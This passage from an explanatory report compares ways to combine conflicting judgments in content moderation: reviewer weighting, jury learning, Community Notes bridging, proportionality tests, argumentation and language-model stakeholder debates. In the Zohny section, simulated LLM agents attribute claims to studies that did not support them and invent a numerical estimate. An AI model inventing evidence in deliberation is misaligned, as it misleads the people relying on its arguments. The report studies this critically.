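Requiring four votes out of five narrows the gap, but it removes fewer comments than a simple majority would, so users get less protection overall. Letting any one reviewer remove a comment widens the gap in both directions. With a simple majority of five reviewers, LGB users caught up only when LGB people made up about 70% of the reviewer pool, and Black users caught up with White users only when Black people made up about 60%.

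The exact thresholds are uncertain. Only 56% of the comments had a toxicity rating from any LGB respondent, and only 17% had two or more. When an LGB moderator decided alone, the comment's "LGB rating" was therefore often that same person's rating, which inflates the apparent benefit of having moderators from one's own group. This overlap affects the panel rules less, but Chen and Lee estimated most of the votes with a model. The study also measures only the toxicity that users are spared, not the harmless posts that are lost, so it can't show whether a pool that protects gay users better would also leave the joke up.

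### Equal weight to each group

Under this rule, the platform averages the percentages of each group that call the post harmful. For the joke, that is (75% + 0%)/2 = 37.5%. This gives each gay annotator four times the weight of each of the others. A smaller weight would also have kept the joke up. If each gay annotator counts *m* times, the share for removal is 6/(8 + 2*m*), which is below half when *m* is greater than 2.

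The main advantage is that the result no longer depends on whom the platform recruited. If opinions within each group stay the same, the result is still about 37.5% with five gay annotators and five others, or with two gay annotators and eighty others. The rule also protects a small group from losing every vote simply because it is small.

Weighting the two groups equally can let a few people decide the result. If one of the two gay annotators changes her mind, the average becomes (75% + 50%)/2 = 62.5%, and the platform removes the joke. The remedy is to recruit more annotators from the smaller group, not just to give more weight to the few it already has.

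The rule's result also depends on how the platform draws the groups, which it has to do before it can weight them equally. If it divides the eight out-group annotators into four straight men and four straight women, with three in each group calling the joke harmful, the average over three groups is (75% + 75% + 0%)/3 = 50%. The joke is now exactly at the threshold, although no annotator has changed an answer.

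### More weight to the group concerned

A platform can go further and give the people a post is about most or all of the say. One argument for this is that they are more likely to know what the words mean, since a gay man can usually tell a friendly use of the slur from a hostile one. Another is that both kinds of mistake harm them, because a missed attack hurts them and a wrongful removal silences them.

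*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested how far in-group and out-group annotators differ. The researchers started with 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. A language model wrote two conversations around each statement, one harmful and one harmless. The researchers discarded the low-quality conversations and kept 4,302, for a total of 6,822 items. Three in-group and three out-group annotators, all living in the United States, rated each item from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the group concerned. The dataset has about 40,000 ratings from 828 people.

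The in-group and out-group disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. When they disagreed, the out-group usually saw harm where the in-group saw none, which the researchers call "amplified harm". This was especially common for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people, and also more common for posts about Black people. For posts about Asian people, the out-group more often missed harm that the in-group saw. A platform that relies on outsiders can therefore be too strict with posts about one group and too lax with posts about another.

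The researchers also trained the same small language model on different sets of labels and scored each version by its agreement with in-group annotators:

| Training labels | Agreement with in-group labels |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Out-group | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| In-group | 75.2% |

In-group labels did best, but their lead over the combined labels was only about two posts in a test of 669. The scoring also favours in-group labels because it counts in-group opinion as the correct answer. The results show that a model trained without in-group labels is worse at predicting the in-group's views. They provide almost no evidence that a platform must exclude everyone else's labels, and they can't show that in-group views ought to prevail.

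One objection is that members of the same group disagree with each other. Some gay men use the slur among friends, and others never want to see it. Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that a group's average hides this range. Their annotators agreed little on posts about LGBTQ+ people, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30. Supporters can reply that the distribution of views within a divided group may still differ from everyone else's. That reply supports recruiting many members of the group and counting their votes separately, but not asking one gay reviewer to speak for all gay people.

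A harder problem is that the group a post concerns may have an interest in suppressing it. Members of a church may sincerely find criticism of its doctrine harmful, and if they have most of the votes, they can veto it. Many posts also concern several groups. One item in the ModelCitizens dataset argues that women should not wear the hijab because it is a symbol of oppression. Muslims and women both have a claim to be the group concerned, and Muslim women belong to both.

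A platform could limit this danger by giving in-group annotators extra weight only on what they know more about, which is what a post means, such as whether the slur is an attack in this context. A wider panel or the platform's written policy would settle whether attacks of that kind should stay up. The church members could then explain that a phrase is an insult, but they could not make criticism of their doctrine a violation. This division helps less when the dispute is over how much harm a word does, because the people who bear that harm then have a further claim to be heard.

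Any set of weights is a political choice, and critics can reasonably ask who gave the platform the right to make it. Majority vote doesn't avoid the problem, since it gives the most weight to whichever group supplied the most annotators. Even though every rule involves such a choice, a platform still has to justify the weights it picks, apply them to groups it finds less sympathetic, and let people challenge them.

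### A chosen jury of simulated annotators

Asking a balanced panel about every post would be far too slow. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed simulating one. Their method works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator would rate a new post, using the text, the annotator's past ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to.
2. The platform allocates the seats on a jury, often twelve, for example six to gay jurors and six to others.
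3. The system draws annotators who fit those seats, predicts their votes and combines them.
4. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the researchers' tests, and takes the verdict of the median jury.

The share of juries that reach the same verdict shows how much the result depends on who happened to be drawn. For the joke, suppose every gay juror votes to keep it, each other juror has a 75% chance of voting to remove it, and removal takes seven votes:

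| Gay jurors out of twelve | Juries that remove the joke |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 13% |

The median jury removes the joke with three gay jurors and keeps it with four. Gordon and colleagues call the smallest change of seats that reverses a verdict a counterfactual jury. If the platform starts with two gay jurors, it has to give gay jurors two more seats to keep the joke. A platform can also use a conditional jury, which reserves some seats for the group that a post concerns. This gives the affected group extra weight only where it is relevant, but it fails if the software misidentifies the subject of the post.

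The researchers trained their system on about 107,000 comments with five ratings each, the same dataset that Chen and Lee later used. They asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the annotator pool behind an ordinary classifier, which was 74% White. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of that classifier's decisions, and reversals were more common on comments that divided the annotators. The reversals show that the choice of jury matters, but they don't show that the new decisions were better.

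The same study has some of the clearest evidence that demographic data predict individual views poorly. On the scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier missed an individual annotator's rating by 0.90 on average. Adding race, gender, politics and other group information reduced the error only to 0.81. When the model could also learn from the annotator's own past ratings, the error fell much further, to 0.61.

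Jury learning partly answers this objection, because it models individuals and uses group membership only to choose jurors. Two gay jurors can vote differently, and the interface shows where each stands within the group. But an average error of 0.61 is large when one point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic". The errors partly cancel across a jury, and the average error for panels of ten was 0.27. They won't cancel if the model makes the same error for a whole group, for instance because few gay annotators rated posts with reclaimed slurs.

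Simulated jurors also can't ask who wrote the joke, hear an argument or change their minds. But they are fast, and they provide a record of whose predicted views decided the case. The section on acceptance covers how users regard juries of real people.

Whoever allocates the jury seats has a lot of power. Gordon and colleagues accept that a platform could pick a biased jury, or use a jury to avoid responsibility for its policy. They recommend that platforms publish the jury's composition and let those affected dispute it, much as lawyers in a US court can object to the exclusion of jurors. They also warn about privacy, because a platform that wants gay jurors has to record which annotators are gay, and a leak could expose people who expected this to stay private.

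### Different rules for different communities

A platform can let communities set their own standards instead of combining everyone's judgments into one. People who disagree about values can then use different spaces without having to settle the disagreement. For example, a group for gay men could allow the slur while a general news forum bans it. Reddit already works partly this way, and its volunteers know the local jokes and regular members better than a central reviewer does.

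Central standards can fail a community badly. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arab annotators reviewed Arabic posts about the Palestinian-Israeli conflict that Facebook had deleted. They judged most of the deletions wrong, both under Facebook's own rules and in their personal opinions. Their judgments under Facebook's rules suggest that many of the deletions were errors Facebook could have avoided by applying its existing rules competently, without a separate rule for Arabic speakers.

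The annotators also disagreed among themselves. Their chance-corrected agreement on their personal opinions was 0.366, where 1 is perfect. Local rules therefore still require a way to combine conflicting judgments, and a local majority can silence a minority just as a global one can. For example, gay members of a conservative religious community might fare worse under its rules than under the platform's.

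Local rules can also protect abuse. Members of a forum devoted to mocking gay people may all agree that its posts are acceptable, while the people they mock have no vote. The usual answer is to set a minimum standard for the whole platform, for example against threats and targeted harassment, and let communities set their own rules beyond it. This works for the worst cases, but the platform still has to decide what the minimum standard covers, which brings back the original disagreement on a smaller scale.

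A member might also share the joke from the gay men's group to a general feed, where readers don't know the group or its customs. The platform could apply the rule of the place where each reader sees the post, leaving the joke up in the group but keeping it out of the general feed. That respects both communities, but it is only practical on services with clear boundaries between spaces, because a single public feed has no obvious local majority to consult.

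### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses another rule, which researchers call a bridging rule. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears publicly only if X finds that enough contributors "from different points of view" rated it helpful.

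X did not start with it. Until 28 February 2022 a note needed helpful ratings from at least 84% of raters, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. That let a large and united political camp publish notes by itself. The current system first estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives its core model, which predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

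*r̂*_un = *μ* + *i*_u + *i*_n + *f*_u *f*_n

Here *μ* is the general level of ratings, *i*_u is how generous the rater is, and *i*_n is how helpful the note seems after accounting for the other terms. The product of the viewpoint scores *f*_u and *f*_n is large and positive when the rater and note are on the same side, and negative when they are on opposite sides. This product therefore explains most of a helpful rating from a like-minded rater, so the rating adds little to *i*_n.

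The model counts helpful as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. It chooses the values that minimise

Σ(*r*_un − *r̂*_un)² + 0.15(*μ*² + *i*_u² + *i*_n²) + 0.03(*f*_u² + *f*_n²).

The last two terms are penalties that pull the estimates towards zero. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so when either could explain a pattern of support, the model tends to attribute the pattern to viewpoint. The core model publishes a note if *i*_n is at least 0.40, *f*_n lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes further checks.

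In a simplified example, 80 raters have a viewpoint score of +1 and 20 have a score of −1. The general level and the raters' generosity add up to 0.30, and the penalties are left out for now.

| | Helpful, larger camp | Helpful, smaller camp | Helpful overall | *i*_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 100% | 25% | 85% | 0.325 |
| Note Q | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.45 |

For note P, the midpoint between the camps is 0.625, and subtracting 0.30 leaves 0.325. The bridging rule rejects P and publishes Q, whereas the old rule would have done the opposite.

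Because of the penalty, whether a note reaches the threshold also depends on how many people have rated it. Laprevotte shows that the penalty is equivalent to adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If a note's ratings exceed what the other terms predict by *r̄* on average, then after *k* ratings its score is *r̄k*/(*k* + 8.97). Note Q, with an *r̄* of 0.45, needs 72 ratings to reach 0.40. Of about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every other core check, a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Since late 2025, X has used a second model that can publish some notes with fewer ratings.

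Some evidence suggests that the published notes are good. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate. The evidence that bridging improved the notes is weaker. Bertani and colleagues had ten people assess 160 notes from before and after the change. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Contributors' estimated viewpoints became less sharply divided, though other changes on the platform could partly explain this.

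### Why the rule does not carry over to removals

When raters can't agree on a note, X doesn't show it, and the post stays as it was. A removal system has no neutral outcome, since the post either stays up or comes down. If removal requires agreement across the divide, every contested post stays up, including an attack on gay people that one camp finds acceptable, so that camp can veto protection for people it dislikes. If the platform instead requires agreement to keep a post, it removes every contested post, and either camp can silence the other. The bridging rule doesn't determine which default is right. Like the choice of threshold, that depends on the relative harm of a missed attack and a wrongful removal.

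A wrongful removal is also more harmful than a bad note, because it takes away the speech itself instead of adding text that readers can ignore. But a threat can do its damage before enough people have rated it. Only about 9% of proposed notes on X are published, on average 26 hours after the post. Bertani and colleagues estimate that half of a post's reposts occur within about six hours. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong as those behind several notes that X has already published. In a test on past data, this method published many more notes than X's system, but for notes that both published, the median time saved was only 0.9 hours.

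The rule may also bridge the wrong divide. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X's model gives each person a single viewpoint score "to avoid overfitting". In practice the score often follows the split between left and right. Suppose the ten people who judged the joke are evenly split between left and right, and each side has one gay annotator and three of the six people who call the joke harmful. Then 60% of each side calls it harmful, so the model would detect no division, even though both gay annotators disagree with most of the others. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* warns of this danger in countries where ethnicity, religion, language and caste divide people in ways that one score can't capture. Majority groups might then agree on a misleading or harmful note about a minority.

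Dissenters may also lose influence. Bertani and colleagues describe a filter that excludes raters who regularly diverge from the consensus. It screens out careless and partisan raters, but it could exclude a small group who consistently see something others miss. Organised groups could manipulate the result too, and Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. In a removal system, the same tactic could keep harassment online. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) reports that X has added defences, including software that detects groups of accounts that rate together.

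Meta intends community notes for misinformation that falls short of its standard for removal, and it continues to remove misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. A bridging score could still inform a removal decision as one piece of evidence. If people who usually disagree all call a post a threat, a platform has good reason to act quickly. If they don't agree, someone still has to weigh the reasons on each side.

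## Weighing values by argument

A panel that votes six to four to remove the joke gives the joke's author no reasoning he could dispute. A platform can get reasons along with a decision by testing whether a restriction is proportionate, using software to work out which of several conflicting arguments withstand the others, or having language models debate on behalf of the people affected.

### The proportionality test

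International human rights law allows a state to restrict expression only if the restriction meets three requirements:

- Legality: the rule is public and clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
- Legitimate aim: the restriction serves one of a limited list of aims, such as protecting the rights of others.
- Necessity and proportionality: the restriction can achieve its aim, no less intrusive measure would do so, and the cost to expression is in proportion to the interest at stake.

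The test comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds states, not companies. The Oversight Board uses the test to interpret Meta's voluntary human rights commitments.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision of December 2023 concerned an Instagram video from Gaza. The video showed the aftermath of a strike on or near the hospital, with injured and lifeless people on the ground, including a child with a severe head wound. The caption blamed the "usurping occupation", meaning the Israeli army, and tagged news and human rights organisations. Meta's software removed the video under a rule against showing internal organs, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifier gave a high confidence score. Meta had lowered its removal threshold for graphic content after the Hamas attacks of 7 October and had not yet raised it.

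After the Board selected the case, Meta concluded that it couldn't tell whether the video showed organs. It restored the video behind a warning screen, hid it from users under 18 and stopped recommending it to adults.

On legality, the Board repeated an earlier criticism. Meta's stated purpose for the policy allowed graphic posts that raise awareness of human rights abuses, but the specific rule banned every video of visible organs outside a medical setting and gave reviewers no option of a warning screen. On aims, the Board accepted that Meta was protecting the privacy of the people shown and the health of children who might see the video. It then assessed the measures:

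| Measure | Effect on the audience | The Board's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nobody can see the video | Not justified |
| Warning screen | Viewers choose whether to see it | Justified |
| Age limit of 18 | Only adults can see it | Justified |
| No recommendations to adults | Fewer adults come across it | Not justified |

A warning screen is less intrusive than removal and already keeps people from seeing the video against their will. Removal would add little protection for viewers and take the video away from everyone, so the Board could reject it without deciding how much safety is worth a given loss of expression. The limit on recommendations required that judgment because it reduces how many people come across the footage. The Board rejected the limit because the public interest in evidence of possible war crimes was very high and Meta was already showing the video only to adults.

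People who apply the same test can still reach opposite results. In the Oversight Board's *Video after Nigeria church attack* (2023), a user had added hashtags about shooting to footage of the victims. The Board agreed unanimously that without the hashtags, the video should have a warning screen. With the hashtags, a majority still favoured restoring the video, but a minority thought they looked sadistic and could traumatise survivors and victims' families. In the minority's view, a warning screen did not achieve the aim because it would not reduce that harm. The test narrows the dispute to how much the hashtags hurt survivors and how much weight that harm deserves, but does not resolve it.

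The man who posted the joke could use the same steps to contest its removal. He could argue that a rule against slurs doesn't make clear whether gay users may use the word about themselves. He could accept the aim of protecting gay people from abuse but deny that removing a friendly joke serves that aim. He could also propose a milder measure, such as hiding the word from readers who have asked not to see it.

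The test is slow, though, and a good decision in one case doesn't automatically change later ones. In a 2022 decision on a graphic video from Sudan, the Oversight Board approved restoring the footage behind a warning screen and asked Meta to add an exception for awareness-raising to the rule. Meta kept removal as the default and considers the exception only for cases escalated to its specialist teams, according to the Oversight Board's *Graphic Content in Awareness-Raising Context* (2026). The 2026 decision covered four more posts that Meta admitted removing by mistake, including a news report about a Ukrainian soldier whose captors had cut his throat.

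The Oversight Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026) added two more videos of people apparently killed in the crackdown on protests that January. Meta restored both behind a warning screen, for adults only. The Board published both decisions about seven months after the videos were posted, although it notes that much of the value of such footage lies in the first hours and days. A platform that keeps reversing itself on the same ground has probably not built the principle into the rule and software used for the first decision.

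### Arguments that attack one another

Formal argumentation describes a dispute precisely enough for software to work through it. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) presents an architecture that uses this method. A software representative for each stakeholder supplies norms and the values they serve. If every stakeholder considers some available action ethical, the system takes it. Otherwise, it turns the norms into arguments and works out which arguments attack which.

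One example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. The system can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police.

| Argument | Source | Values |
|---|---|---|
| A. Tell the parents, and therefore not the police | Parents | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B. Tell the police, because this is illegal | Law | Health, legality |
| C. Don't report customers unless the law requires it | Manufacturer | Good to consumers, privacy |
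| D. Medical use does not count as illegal | Child | None |
| E. The use is recreational | Sensors and background knowledge | None |

Arguments A and C contradict the conclusion of B, which is called rebutting. Under D, the teenager is smoking, but this does not make the behaviour illegal, which is called undercutting. E contradicts one of D's assumptions, which is called undermining.

The system then looks for sets of arguments that can stand together. No argument in such a set may attack another, and the set must attack any outside argument that attacks one of its members. Nothing attacks E, so the system accepts E and rejects D. Two sets remain, {B, E} and {A, C, E}, and adding any other argument to either would create a contradiction. Both sets are consistent, so logic alone is not enough to choose between them.

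The choice depends on a ranking of the values. Liao and colleagues rank legality first, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health. Under what they call the democratic principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if, for every value in the second set, the first contains a value that ranks at least as high. The set with B contains legality, which outranks every value in the other set, so the house calls the police.

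The same steps also justify the decision. The house calls the police because a minor smoked marijuana and the law forbids it. The medical exception does not apply because the use was recreational, and the parents' and manufacturer's objections fail because they rest on values ranked below legality. Anyone who disagrees can see which fact, norm or ranking to challenge.

Suppose the argument for removing the joke is that slurs hurt readers, and the argument for keeping it is that the man is describing himself. A third argument, that the rule against slurs does not cover self-description, undercuts the argument for removal. If nobody disputes that the author is gay, the third argument holds and the joke stays up, without any ranking of safety against expression. If the platform has evidence that the account belongs to someone else who is mocking gay men, that evidence undermines the third argument.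 The first two then conflict, and only a ranking can decide between them. The method therefore separates disputes about facts from disputes about values, which a vote mixes together.

Its main gap is that someone has to supply the ranking, and Liao and colleagues assume one. If privacy ranks above legality, the same five arguments lead the house not to call the police. The decision also depends on the rule for comparing sets of values. Under an alternative called the elitist principle, one set is at least as good as another if none of its values ranks below the lowest value in the other. Both sets contain health, the lowest-ranked value, so they tie and the house has no basis for choosing. Someone also has to write each stakeholder's norms, and the method leaves out any objection that nobody has written down.

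An experiment with language models shows how much power comes from setting the values. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) built a debate system whose judge scores each side separately on logic and ethics, then combines the scores using weights that the user chooses. Suppose a critic scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, and a defender scores 0.5 and 0.8. The critic wins if the user counts only logic but loses if the user counts only ethics.

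The researchers had an empiricist and a believer in the supernatural debate whether free will exists, ten times under each setting. The empiricist came out ahead when the judge used logic alone or combined it with duty-based ethics. When the judge used only duty-based ethics, the believer came out ahead, even though the arguments were similar. The experiment was small and philosophical, but a platform that uses a model as judge faces the same problem, because whoever writes the judge's instructions ranks the values, perhaps without publishing the ranking.

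### Debates between simulated stakeholders

Language models can argue in ordinary prose, so nobody has to translate each stakeholder's position into formal norms. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) first asked four models, each working alone, to think step by step about everyday moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, 15–31% of answers named at most one affected party, and 50–72% expressed no uncertainty. Their own prompt has the model name a protagonist, list the stakeholders, follow the consequences at least two steps ahead and state what is uncertain before deciding. It reduced the share of answers naming at most one party to about 1% or less, and the share expressing no uncertainty to 1–24%. These figures measure what the answers mention, not whether the decisions were better.

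The researchers then used the prompt in a debate between three agents, all copies of one model. One represents the person who has to decide, another represents the person most affected, and the last represents a third party.

1. Each agent writes a statement using the prompt.
2. The agents rebut one another and restate their positions.
3. A moderator model drafts a compromise, which each agent accepts, accepts with changes or rejects.
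4. The moderator merges the requested changes into a single proposal.
5. Each agent votes to accept or reject the proposal, with no other option.

Cooper and Velásquez compared this procedure with simpler ones:

| Procedure | Full consensus |
|---|---|
| Debate with a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| Debate in which agents can propose new actions | 9% |
| Moderator's compromise, with changes allowed | 0% |
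| Merged proposal, accept or reject only | 95% |

The researchers planned 100 debates, with ten runs of each combination of five scenarios and two models. Of these, 82 produced a compromise and reached the final vote, and 78 of the 82 ended in full consensus. The consensus rate is 95% among debates that reached the vote, or 78% if the other 18 count as failures.

Agents refused the proposal in only four of 246 votes. All four refusals came from agents speaking for the most affected person or the third party, and none from the agent speaking for the decision-maker. One of the refusing agents spoke for a senior colleague in a dilemma about a pharmaceutical whistleblower, and another for a future pedestrian in a dilemma about an engineer of self-driving cars. Cooper and Velásquez interpret a refusal as a sign that the proposal damages something the stakeholder can't give up, and they suggest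 sending such cases to a person. That is a sensible use of the vote, but whether an agent refuses may depend on which model it runs on. Every vote in the debates run with GPT-4o was unanimous, so all four refusals came from GPT-5.4 Nano.

The jump from 0% to 95% is also weak evidence of persuasion, because two things changed between the last two procedures. The moderator added the agents' requests to the proposal, and the agents could no longer accept with changes. Every agent in the earlier round wanted a different change, so removing that option could have produced much of the agreement by itself. None of the four procedures put the original compromise to an accept-or-reject vote, which would have separated the two effects. Language models may also agree too easily. Wawer and Chudziak cite research in which groups of models reached premature consensus within two rounds.

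A second set of 60 debates, on 30 everyday dilemmas, had a similar result. The agents agreed early in 22 of them, and 35 of the other 38 ended in full consensus. Cooper and Velásquez report this as 100% "combined convergence", which includes the three debates in which the agents did not all agree. They also state that such convergence is not the consent of real stakeholders. No human raters took part in the study.

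The forced vote could make a moderation team's records misleading. Suppose an agent for the joke's author wants it left alone, an agent for readers wants it removed, and all three agents accept the moderator's proposal of a warning label. The real author may object strongly to a label that marks his description of himself as offensive, but the record would show that his side had agreed.

### Who sits on the panel

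Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, tested what happens when the members of a simulated panel change. Zohny's system, ADEPT, gives each agent an ethical theory or a professional role. The agents make opening statements, rebut one another and vote by secret ballot on a fixed set of options. Two panels of six debated how an English health service should allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. They could choose among four policies:

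- reassessment: reassess patients every 48 hours and move ventilators away from those who are getting worse;
- lottery: rank patients by prognosis and settle ties with a lottery that favours deprived areas and health workers;
- no reallocation: allocate each ventilator once and never withdraw it to help someone else;
- essential workers: use reassessment but give essential workers extra points.

Four agents sat on both panels, and Zohny replaced the other two.

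| Agent | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | No reallocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | not on panel |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | not on panel |
| Deontologist | not on panel | No reallocation |
| Legal adviser | not on panel | Lottery |

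The lottery won by four votes to two both times, but three of the four returning agents changed their votes. (The number who changed is four in the paper's abstract but three in its vote tables.) The legal adviser had argued that no English legal authority supports withdrawing a ventilator merely to give it to another patient. The nurse and the consequentialist, who had cast the only two votes for reassessment, then abandoned it, and the consequentialist began to count lawsuits and the loss of public trust as harms.

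Zohny concludes that the choice of perspectives can materially change the outcome. In these debates it changed the arguments, the coalition and the runner-up, but not the winning policy. Each panel was run only once, and the model's settings allowed its answers to vary between runs, so simply rerunning the first panel might have changed three votes. A platform could check this by running each panel twenty times and comparing the variation within panels with the variation between them.

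If the winning option stays the same, that isn't strong evidence that the decision was sound either. The same model played all twelve roles, and Zohny suggests that it may favour options that look fair and uncontroversial. Six agents with different job titles can therefore share one bias, and their agreement would look like independent support when it isn't.

The agents' arguments also contained invented evidence. The care ethicist attributed claims about moral distress and public confidence to two studies that did not support them. The consequentialist offset a small loss of life with a gain of about 75 quality-adjusted life years from preserved trust and other benefits, but had no data to support the number. A human committee could ask where the number came from, and so could the other agents, but the agents have no sources to check it against. In a moderation debate, an agent might invent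 a survey showing that most gay readers find the slur harmful, and that survey could decide the case.

### Tests on moderation cases

There appears to be no published test in which simulated stakeholders deliberate on real moderation cases and the people they represent judge the result. Several studies come close, but each leaves out part of that test.

Wawer and Chudziak's five sets of instructions, described earlier, were tested on real posts, but the five versions of the model judged each post separately, without responding to the others. A measure combining their reasons and decisions correlated with human disagreement at 0.41, accounting for about 17% of the variation. This correlation doesn't show that the "free expression" version argued as real defenders of free expression would.

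Instead of forcing consensus, Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, propose using the pattern of disagreement to decide what happens next:

| | Similar reasons | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Agents largely agree | Decide automatically | Decide automatically and keep the different explanations |
| Agents disagree | Send to a person | Look for more context |

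As in their other study, the scheme treats similar reasons with different decisions as a likely value conflict, while different reasons suggest missing information. High-risk cases go to a person either way. A check on 600 posts gave only slight support for treating the two kinds of disagreement differently, as average human disagreement was 0.78 for similar reasons and 0.75 for different ones. The scheme flagged 85% of the most disputed posts, but only 40% of the posts it flagged were among the most disputed. Those rates imply that it flagged about 70% of the sample, which would overwhelm most review teams. The share could be lower in ordinary traffic, because the sample was deliberately chosen to cover different levels of disagreement.

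Other systems use debate or consultation to classify posts. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes models acting as prosecutor, defender and judge, and cites research in which this arrangement improved decisions on ambiguous content. However, the prosecutor and defender argue for assigned verdicts and don't represent anyone affected. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) comes closer to representation by letting a moderator model consult an agent that simulates the community a post is about. The agent advises the moderator but doesn't negotiate with agents for other groups. Like a single gay reviewer who has to speak for all gay people, it may not represent the whole community, and it also isn't a member of that community.

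Simulations are easier to check when they start from a real person's decisions. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal filter that learns from the posts a user flags. It keeps a separate threshold for each of ten kinds of content, such as insults, violence and dehumanising language, and relies fully on the user's profile after 100 ratings. When its expert agents disagree, an agent that simulates the user can break the tie. The system was up to 32% more accurate than versions without personal profiles, and the user can correct it. But it predicts what one person wants to see, not what that person would accept as a rule for everybody, so it can't settle whether the joke should stay on the platform.

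A platform can still use simulated debates without the forced vote. *KITA AI* (2026), a system for public policy, reports a failure to agree as a result in its own right. In moderation, the debate could produce a list of considerations for a human reviewer, who would check the facts and decide. The computation would be manageable for contested posts. Cooper and Velásquez's full procedure needs about 17 model responses per case, or 238,000 a day for the 14,000 contested posts in the earlier example.

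Before relying on such a list, the platform could test it by asking gay and straight annotators to write down their reasons for keeping or removing a set of contested posts. It could then run the simulated debate without showing the models those reasons. Comparing the two sets of reasons would show which human reasons the agents missed and which of the agents' reasons the annotators rejected.

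## Testing whether a language model applies the values it was given

Suppose the platform adopts the rule "no slurs that attack a person or group", which allows the gay man's joke. A language model applying the rule may still remove the joke because it contains a slur, and the mistake would barely change an accuracy score averaged over thousands of easier posts. The platform therefore has to check separately whether the model's decisions follow the rule.

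### From rule to policy prompt

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, gave moderation by policy prompt its name, "policy-as-prompt". A prompt for the slur rule might look like this:

| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Rule | Slurs that attack a person or group are not allowed. |
| Definition | A slur attacks when it threatens, demeans or expresses contempt for the people it names. |
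| Exceptions | Allow quotation, news reporting, discussion of the word, and friendly use by members of the group. |
| Missing facts | If the decision depends on who the author is and the post does not show it, answer "review". |
| Examples | A man joking about himself and his gay friends: keep. The same word aimed at a stranger: remove. |
| Output format | Answer "keep", "remove" or "review", then name the clause that applies. |

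The fixed output format lets other software act on the answer. The line on missing facts is as much a value choice as the exceptions are, because without it the model will treat an unknown author as either a gay man or an outsider, and nobody at the platform will have decided which.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested which parts of a policy help models moderate posts. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave models short definitions of each violation, either alone or with the reasons for the policy, detailed rules and exceptions, or both. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. They also raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations found, by up to 25%. With the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60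 on a random sample of 1,000 posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's moderation service. Only about 27 of those posts broke the rules, so a handful of decisions could change these scores noticeably.

A platform can also show the model past decisions instead of rules. Gemini 3.5 did about as well with typical examples (0.59), at nearly three times the cost. When shown the past decisions most similar to each new post instead, models flagged too much. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) found that similar past cases helped one system, Jev, pick the correct rule, but often changed only how frequently another, Laya, flagged posts. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes changing policy by relabelling the stored cases instead of rewording a prompt. A model that relies on past decisions inherits moderators' mistakes, as it does from training labels.

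### Why the prompt does not fully govern the model

Rewording a policy can change a model's decisions even when the meaning stays the same. Palla and colleagues at Spotify had GPT-4o-mini judge 2,115 playlist requests, which moderators had helped to label, using several versions of one policy. The model was most accurate with a version organized into sections and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy one. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, gave almost the same average accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but led to different decisions on some of the same requests. Tidying a prompt can therefore change the outcome for particular users without changing the policy or the overall accuracy. Adding content, such as further facts and examples, improved average accuracy, though not equally for every category.

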